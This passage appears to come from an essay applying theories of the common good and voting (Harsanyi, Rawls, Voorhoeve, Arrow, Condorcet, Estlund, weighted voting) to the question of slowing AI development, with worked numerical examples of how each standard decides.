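| Largest individual loss | Smaller loss for whoever loses most | Continue (1 to 2) | Slow (0.5 to 1) |

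In the original example, the answer depends on the standard. With the better-designed slowdown, every standard except unanimity favors slowing. Interests still conflict, and an investor who votes in her own interest will still vote against it. But people who disagree about the right standard can now agree on the correct option.

Unanimity is the hardest standard to object to, because nobody has to lose for anyone else's benefit. But it doesn't select a policy when interests conflict, and keeping the present policy in those cases also harms people.

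To apply the majority interest, we only need to know who gains, not how much. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, cite an argument that majority rule is the best approximation to the largest total gain when nobody can compare the sizes of different people's gains. Berndt Rasmussen shows how badly majority rule can work when the sizes differ. In her example, a pub's customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of them desperately want football, a third can't stand entrance fees, and a third are allergic to smoke. On each issue, the other two-thirds mildly prefer the opposite. Golf, the fee and smoking therefore all win, and nobody comes to the pub because each customer has lost on the issue that matters most to them.

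### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The best-known defense of total welfare appeals to what a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the community. In the original example, her expected welfare would be 12.70 if AI continues and 12.65 if it slows, so she should choose to continue. The economist John Harsanyi based his theory of morality on this kind of choice. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his description of "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual."

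Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, connects the impartial standard to Adam Smith's impartial but sympathetic spectator. He treats ethics as the theory of rational behavior on behalf of society as a whole, and concludes that society should maximize average welfare, which is the same as maximizing total welfare when the population is fixed. He applies the standard to general rules rather than single acts, so a small gain in welfare does not justify breaking a promise or violating someone's rights.

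John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. In his version, people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, talents or social position. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, because they choose only once and must live with the result. He denied that they would treat every position as equally likely and gamble on the best average outcome.

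Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* summarizes Rawls's principles as guaranteeing equal basic liberties and allowing economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The principles also require fair equality of opportunity. They apply to a society's institutions and to goods such as liberty and income, so the worst-off standard in the table simplifies them.

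Harsanyi thought that Rawls's theory led to some highly irrational choices. Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* gives an example of what can go wrong if the worst-off always come first. A town council can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the ocean. If it improves the park, Ann's welfare is 49 and Bob's is 52. If it removes the wall, Ann's is 79 and Bob's is 48. The worst-off standard favors the park because the lower welfare level is then 49 instead of 48. Ann forgoes 30 units of welfare so that Bob can gain 4, although both already live fairly well.

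### Giving priority without ignoring everyone else

Prioritarian weighting avoids this result because it does not always decide in favor of the worse off. In the original example, slowing AI means that employees and poor people gain 65 units in total and investors lose 70. Slowing is better if each unit gained by employees and poor people counts about 8% more than a unit lost by investors. Prioritarians would therefore favor slowing unless they gave the worse off only very slight priority.

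One way to set the weights is to take the square root of each person's welfare before adding, as Voorhoeve does in some examples. Raising someone's welfare from 2 to 3 then adds 0.32 to the sum, while raising it from 20 to 21 adds 0.11. With these weights, the sum is 348.2 if AI slows and 344.6 if it continues.

A cautious person behind a veil of ignorance might make the same calculation for selfish reasons, because avoiding a 2 matters more to her than getting a 20. Harsanyi's argument supports adding the unweighted numbers only if they already reflect how people would choose between risky prospects. If they measure only how well each life goes, an impartial chooser could reasonably give up a little average welfare for a higher minimum.

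### Comparing complaints one by one

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to adding up benefits across people. In his best-known example, which Politika recounts, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a television broadcast for about fifteen minutes. Most people think we should rescue him, even if millions are watching and their small pleasures add up to more than his pain. In Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. One natural way to apply this is to compare the strongest complaint on each side.

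Voorhoeve examines an interpretation called the Complaint Model, in which a person's complaint is stronger the more they lose and the worse off they are. In the wall example, Ann has a much stronger complaint than Bob, so the council should remove the wall. If Bob's welfare were 4 with the park and 0 without it, his complaint would be slightly stronger than Ann's, even though he would still lose only 4 units and she would lose 30.

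If an investor loses 2 units from slowing AI and a poor person loses 1 unit from continuing, the size of the losses alone favors continuing. But if we measure each complaint by the fall in the square root of welfare, the investor's is 0.23 and the poor person's is 0.32, so Scanlon's approach can favor slowing.

Voorhoeve nevertheless rejects the model. He imagines 900 islanders with a disease that gets worse every day until they receive a permanent treatment. A doctor can drive around the island in one direction, treating the first patient on day 1 and the last on day 900. Alternatively, she can start with the last patient on day 2 and treat everyone else two days later than on the first route. That patient would wait 898 days less, so his complaint against the first route is far stronger than anyone else's against the alternative. But under the alternative, each place in the line is treated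 one day later, from the first person treated (day 2 instead of day 1) to the last (day 901 instead of day 900). Voorhoeve thinks moving one patient to the front does not justify these longer waits.

Adding up all the complaints would avoid this result, but the model's verdicts would then always match those of prioritarianism. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, defends a compromise whose justification starts from individuals but in which the number of people can still matter to some extent. It could count ten lost careers as worse than one without letting slightly cheaper software for millions of people outweigh all ten.

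### Why rankings are not enough

Someone who doubts that we can compare different people's welfare might try to define the common good using only each person's ranking of the outcomes. We would then know that an investor does better if AI development continues and an employee does better if it slows, but not which of them has more at stake.

In the 1989 exchange with his coauthors, Estlund warned that Arrow's theorem poses a problem for a common good defined this way. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society can meet four modest conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings and rank one option above another if everyone does. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, and it must not simply copy one person's ranking.

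Grofman and Feld thought that the theorem created problems for voting but not for the existence of a common good. Estlund replied that it applies to any rule that starts from rankings, including rankings of people's true interests, so knowing everyone's interests perfectly would not solve the problem.

To see the difficulty, suppose older workers and students each make up a third of the population. Older workers do best if a pause lasts until they retire and AI then brings better medicine. Students can plan a career with or without advanced AI, but a pause leaves them unsure which to plan for.

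| Group | Continue | Short pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Older workers | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Students | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Total for one person from each group | 16 | 23 | 13 |

Continuing is better than a short pause for investors and students. A short pause is better than a ban for investors and older workers, and a ban is better than continuing for older workers and students. Whatever the community chooses, another option would be better for two-thirds of it.

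The sizes of the gains and losses resolve the conflict. The short pause has the largest total, and the worst-off group under it has 5 units instead of 0. Continuing would give two-thirds of the population slightly more than a short pause would, but older workers would each get 10 units less.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that comparisons of this kind are a well-known way around Arrow's theorem. Elster, in *The Market and the Forum*, also attributes most such impossibility results to the exclusive use of rankings, though he says we do not quite know how to go beyond them. Estlund mentions the possibility that a group whose interests conflict too deeply is not a real community, in which case a definition of the common good need not work for it. But that would leave the group without a common good just when it needed one to settle a dispute.

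Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between only two options. The majority interest therefore gives a clear answer when the only question is whether to slow AI, but it may not when voters can also choose how long to slow it.

Comparing the sizes of complaints does not guarantee a consistent ranking either. Voorhoeve discusses an example by Bertil Tungodden, with three people and three options, in which the strongest complaints produce a cycle. If the options were no pause, a short pause and a long pause, the short pause would be better than no pause because the strongest complaint against it would be 2, compared with 2.5 against no pause. The long pause would be better than the short one (1.5 compared with 2), but no pause would be better than the long one (3 compared with 3.5). Voorhoeve does not consider this irrational, because what a person loses depends on the alternative. But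 the correct option then depends on which other options are available.

### Voters who use the same standard

Condorcet's theorem can apply to voters with conflicting interests if they share a standard. If that standard is total welfare and the theorem applies, an investor outvoted by a large majority that favors slowing AI has good reason to believe that slowing it increases total welfare, even though it costs her money.

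She must be willing to vote that way herself when she thinks the total requires it. Hawthorne quotes John Stuart Mill's view that a person's vote has "no more to do with his personal wishes than the verdict of a juryman." But jurors are given a definition of the crime, whereas a voter who puts her own interests aside still has to decide how to weigh everyone else's.

Suppose 60% of voters try to choose the option that is best for the worst-off, and 40% try to choose the one with the larger total. Each voter has a 90% chance of correctly identifying the option their own standard favors. In the original example, slowing is better for the worst-off and continuing gives the larger total. Slowing therefore gets 58% of the vote, with 54 percentage points from the first group's correct votes and 4 from the second group's mistakes. The voters are unselfish and well informed, but the two groups are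 answering different questions, as in the 1989 exchange on factions, so the result mainly shows which standard is more popular.

Both standards favor the better-designed slowdown, which gets 90% of the vote. People with different standards can therefore pool what they know if their standards favor the same choice. For the theorem to apply in full, the standards would have to agree whatever the facts turn out to be.

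Elster describes opposing views on whether public debate could produce this kind of agreement. In Jürgen Habermas's theory, people in a public debate can't argue for a policy simply because it benefits them, and those who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it. In the opposing view, politics is a struggle between interests, and there is no reason to expect people to agree on which distribution is just. Both could be partly right, since debate might persuade an investor to consider poor people's interests without persuading her that those interests should come first.

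### Does the theorem work for any idea of the public good?

Hawthorne is more optimistic. He surveys ideas of the public good in Aristotle, Locke, Rousseau, Mill and Rawls, and finds that all five think governments should create conditions in which people can pursue good lives. They disagree mainly about the means, such as protecting property or distributing goods fairly. He argues that jury theorems work for any of their ideas of the public good, as long as we use the same one throughout.

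The mathematics supports him, but the differences he treats as secondary could decide a vote on AI. A follower of Locke and a follower of Rawls could both say they want everyone to have a good life, yet the Lockean might object to a pause that reduces the value of people's investments, while the Rawlsian might support it because it protects the poor.

Hawthorne adds that voters do not need a clear idea of the public good, because the theorem depends only on how often they choose the better option, whatever their reasons. Someone who votes for the largest total may usually also choose what is best for the worst-off. Suppose the two standards agree on 80% of decisions, and voters identify the larger total 90% of the time. They then choose what is best for the worst-off in

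0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases. But a large electorate of such voters would be right by the worst-off standard only about 80% of the time, because most of its members would be wrong together whenever the standards disagreed. Hawthorne's versions of the theorem allow for votes that are correlated in this way, and they promise less when the correlation is stronger.

### Evils that everyone wants to avoid

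David Estlund's later theory of democracy requires less agreement. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* (Hall, 2024) quotes Estlund's list of "primary bads": "war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic, and genocide." People with very different values can agree that avoiding these is enormously important, although Estlund allows exceptions such as a war of self-defense. He argues that a democracy that is good at avoiding them will probably also do better than chance on other matters.

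Estlund does not rely on the jury theorem, because shared prejudices can make voters less reliable than a coin flip. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), he puts more trust in public discussion and argues that democratic decisions can have authority even if the procedure is only modestly better than chance. But an electorate of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would not meet even that requirement.

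Hall objects that agreeing to avoid a disaster does not settle how to avoid it. Nearly everyone opposes epidemics, but people still disagree about whether governments or markets should provide health care. Success in avoiding disasters is therefore weak evidence of success on ordinary policies, where people's values differ.

Human extinction caused by AI would fit easily on Estlund's list, which he does not claim is complete. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce everyone's welfare to 0, and slowing AI would prevent it. If r is the risk of catastrophe without slowing, an investor in the original example has an expected welfare of 20(1 − r) if AI continues and 18 if it slows, so she gains from slowing when r is above 10%. The table gives the results for all five standards, using each person's expected welfare.

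| Risk of catastrophe if AI continues | Standards that favor slowing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Majority interest, worst-off |
| 0.4% to 3.3% | Majority interest, worst-off, total welfare |
| 3.3% to 10% | All except unanimity |
| Above 10% | All five |

At a risk of 5%, investors would be better off if AI development continued, but the other four standards favor slowing. A voter who knew this would not have to choose between Harsanyi and Rawls. At a risk of 1%, she would have to decide whether investors' losses from slowing matter more than the smaller losses that continuing would impose on others.

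The table assumes that slowing removes the danger. If people disagree about that, they disagree about a fact, and a vote could help them pool what they know. But slowing could also lead to war, another evil on Estlund's list, if countries used force to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The list provides no way to compare a 2% risk of war with a 1% risk of extinction.

Estlund's approach works best for options that differ only in how well they prevent a disaster. Suppose two safety tests cost the same and delay new models equally, but one detects a larger share of dangerous models. Everyone those models would endanger has a reason to prefer the better test. If a large majority of competent and independent judges agreed on which test was better, their agreement would be good evidence that they were right.

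### Giving more votes to people with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes, as Berndt Rasmussen's weighted majority rule does, so that they can vote in their own interest and still reach an impartial result. In the original example, investors would get two votes each and everyone else one. If everyone voted in their own interest, slowing would lose by 70 votes to 65, the same result as comparing total welfare.

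Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that different weights can produce a prioritarian result. Let I_i(x) be person i's welfare under option x, and let f be a function that gives extra importance to the worse off, such as the square root. In a vote between options x and y, each person receives a number of votes equal to

|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|.

If everyone votes for their own interest, the option with the larger sum of f(I_i) wins. If f is the square root, each investor gets 0.23 votes, each employee 0.15 and each poor person 0.32, so slowing wins by about 11.7 to 8.0.

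Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people would still need to vote even if officials knew how much a decision mattered to each person, because officials may not know which option is better for each person. For example, they may know that AI will greatly affect translators but not whether it will bring them more clients or put them out of work.

In a large community, the method also works when some voters misjudge their own interests. Suppose investors have two votes each and everyone has a 0.6 chance of judging their own interest correctly. In a community of 1,000 with the same proportions as the original example, the option with the larger total wins only about 59% of the time, but with 100,000 people it wins about 99% of the time. This resembles Condorcet's result, except that voters need to judge only what is good for themselves.

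However, people would still disagree about standards when setting the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that the measure of a person's stake should come from a theory of justice, so a community would need to agree on one before the vote. Small errors could also change the result. If officials estimated each investor's stake at 1.8 instead of 2, slowing would win by 65 to 63.

Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses an alternative that would give everyone the same total voting power to spread across all the decisions that affect them. A translator could save her voting power for AI policy by staying out of votes on fishing quotas. Nobody would have to measure her stake, but she would need to know which future decisions would matter most to her.

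Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give experts extra votes when interests conflict, because knowing more about AI does not give someone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts should influence the decision by persuading voters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also count the interests of future generations and have the whole electorate represent them. But those interests can guide a vote only if today's voters consider them, so the method can't rely on self-interest alone.

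How votes are weighted matters less as a shared danger grows. In the earlier example, at a 50% risk of catastrophe, an investor would get eight votes, an employee six and a poor person two, but they would all vote to slow AI.
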